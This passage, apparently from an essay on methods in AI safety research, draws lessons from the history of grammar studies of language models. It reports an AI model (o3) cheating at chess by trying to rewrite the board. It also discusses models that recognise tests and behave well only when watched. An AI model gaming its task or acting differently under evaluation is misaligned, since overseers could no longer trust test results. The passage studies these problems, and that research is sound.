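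Defenders of this research accept much of the criticism, but reply that while controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, a single clear violation is enough to disprove the claim that a model *always* follows its rules. This is right when the violation is unmistakable, but when it is ambiguous, researchers still need a control to show that a violation occurred. In one study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might have been just bad moves. The same study has much clearer evidence against OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

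The two sides also disagree about describing models in terms of beliefs and intentions. Defenders argue that strategic deception can't be defined without them, because a deceiver tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve the word "deception" for cases with evidence that the model represents the truth while saying something else. These positions are closer than they sound, since both require an experiment that distinguishes a lie from a mistake. Such experiments are difficult, and researchers never needed an equivalent for most grammatical tests.

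Finally, models may recognise that they are taking a test. In one experiment, models distinguished transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues object that classifying a transcript is not the same as recognising one's own situation.

Even so, a model that can tell tests from ordinary use can take a shortcut that had no counterpart in the early grammar tests. It could follow the rule "behave well if this looks like a test". It would then pass every test it recognised, so adding more such tests wouldn't help. To distinguish this rule from good behaviour, researchers need situations that the model takes for ordinary use, and they can rarely be sure they have created one.

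### Do tractable proxies divert effort?

All seven lessons are easier to follow with a simple behaviour than with a dangerous one. They could therefore encourage researchers to keep studying sycophancy in multiple-choice questions while learning little about deception.

Sharkey and colleagues make a similar point in their warning about streetlight interpretability. As evidence, they note that researchers have been less successful at finding circuits for arbitrary tasks than for the simple ones they chose to study. Even on a chosen task, a circuit can describe a model's average behaviour well but its response to individual inputs poorly.

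Some critics doubt that studying easier cases will ever explain the harder ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote Hendrycks and Hiscott, who think it "may be intractable" to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. If that is right, careful work on a proxy would produce true statements about the proxy without explaining the behaviour that matters.

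Futrell and Mahowald reply to such pessimism by pointing to what researchers have achieved with language. Their example is the cumulative research on filler-gap dependencies, in which researchers challenged and refined early results and built new experiments on earlier methods and data. This was possible because the phenomenon was tractable enough for other teams to repeat a test and find its mistakes.

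Work on grammar shows that a proxy can support cumulative research, but the evidence is mixed on whether the results help with harder problems. Distributed alignment search did well on tasks outside grammar too, but specific findings, such as the two units that controlled agreement in one LSTM, carried over less well. We also don't know what grammar researchers would have discovered if they had worked on harder problems from the start.

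A proxy is easier to justify if researchers regularly check it against the harder case. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* begins with arithmetic and simple facts, then tests its conclusions on longer conversations without fixed templates. A team could also decide in advance which harder behaviour its results should help predict, and what failure would make it change its approach. Grammar researchers rarely set such conditions, so this recommendation is an inference from their experience.

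Time is the main constraint. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI is advancing so quickly that researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control. The first conclusion about agreement took almost two years to correct, and the delay had few practical consequences. Safety researchers may not have two years, so they have good reason to study the harder behaviour alongside the proxy instead of waiting until they fully understand the latter.
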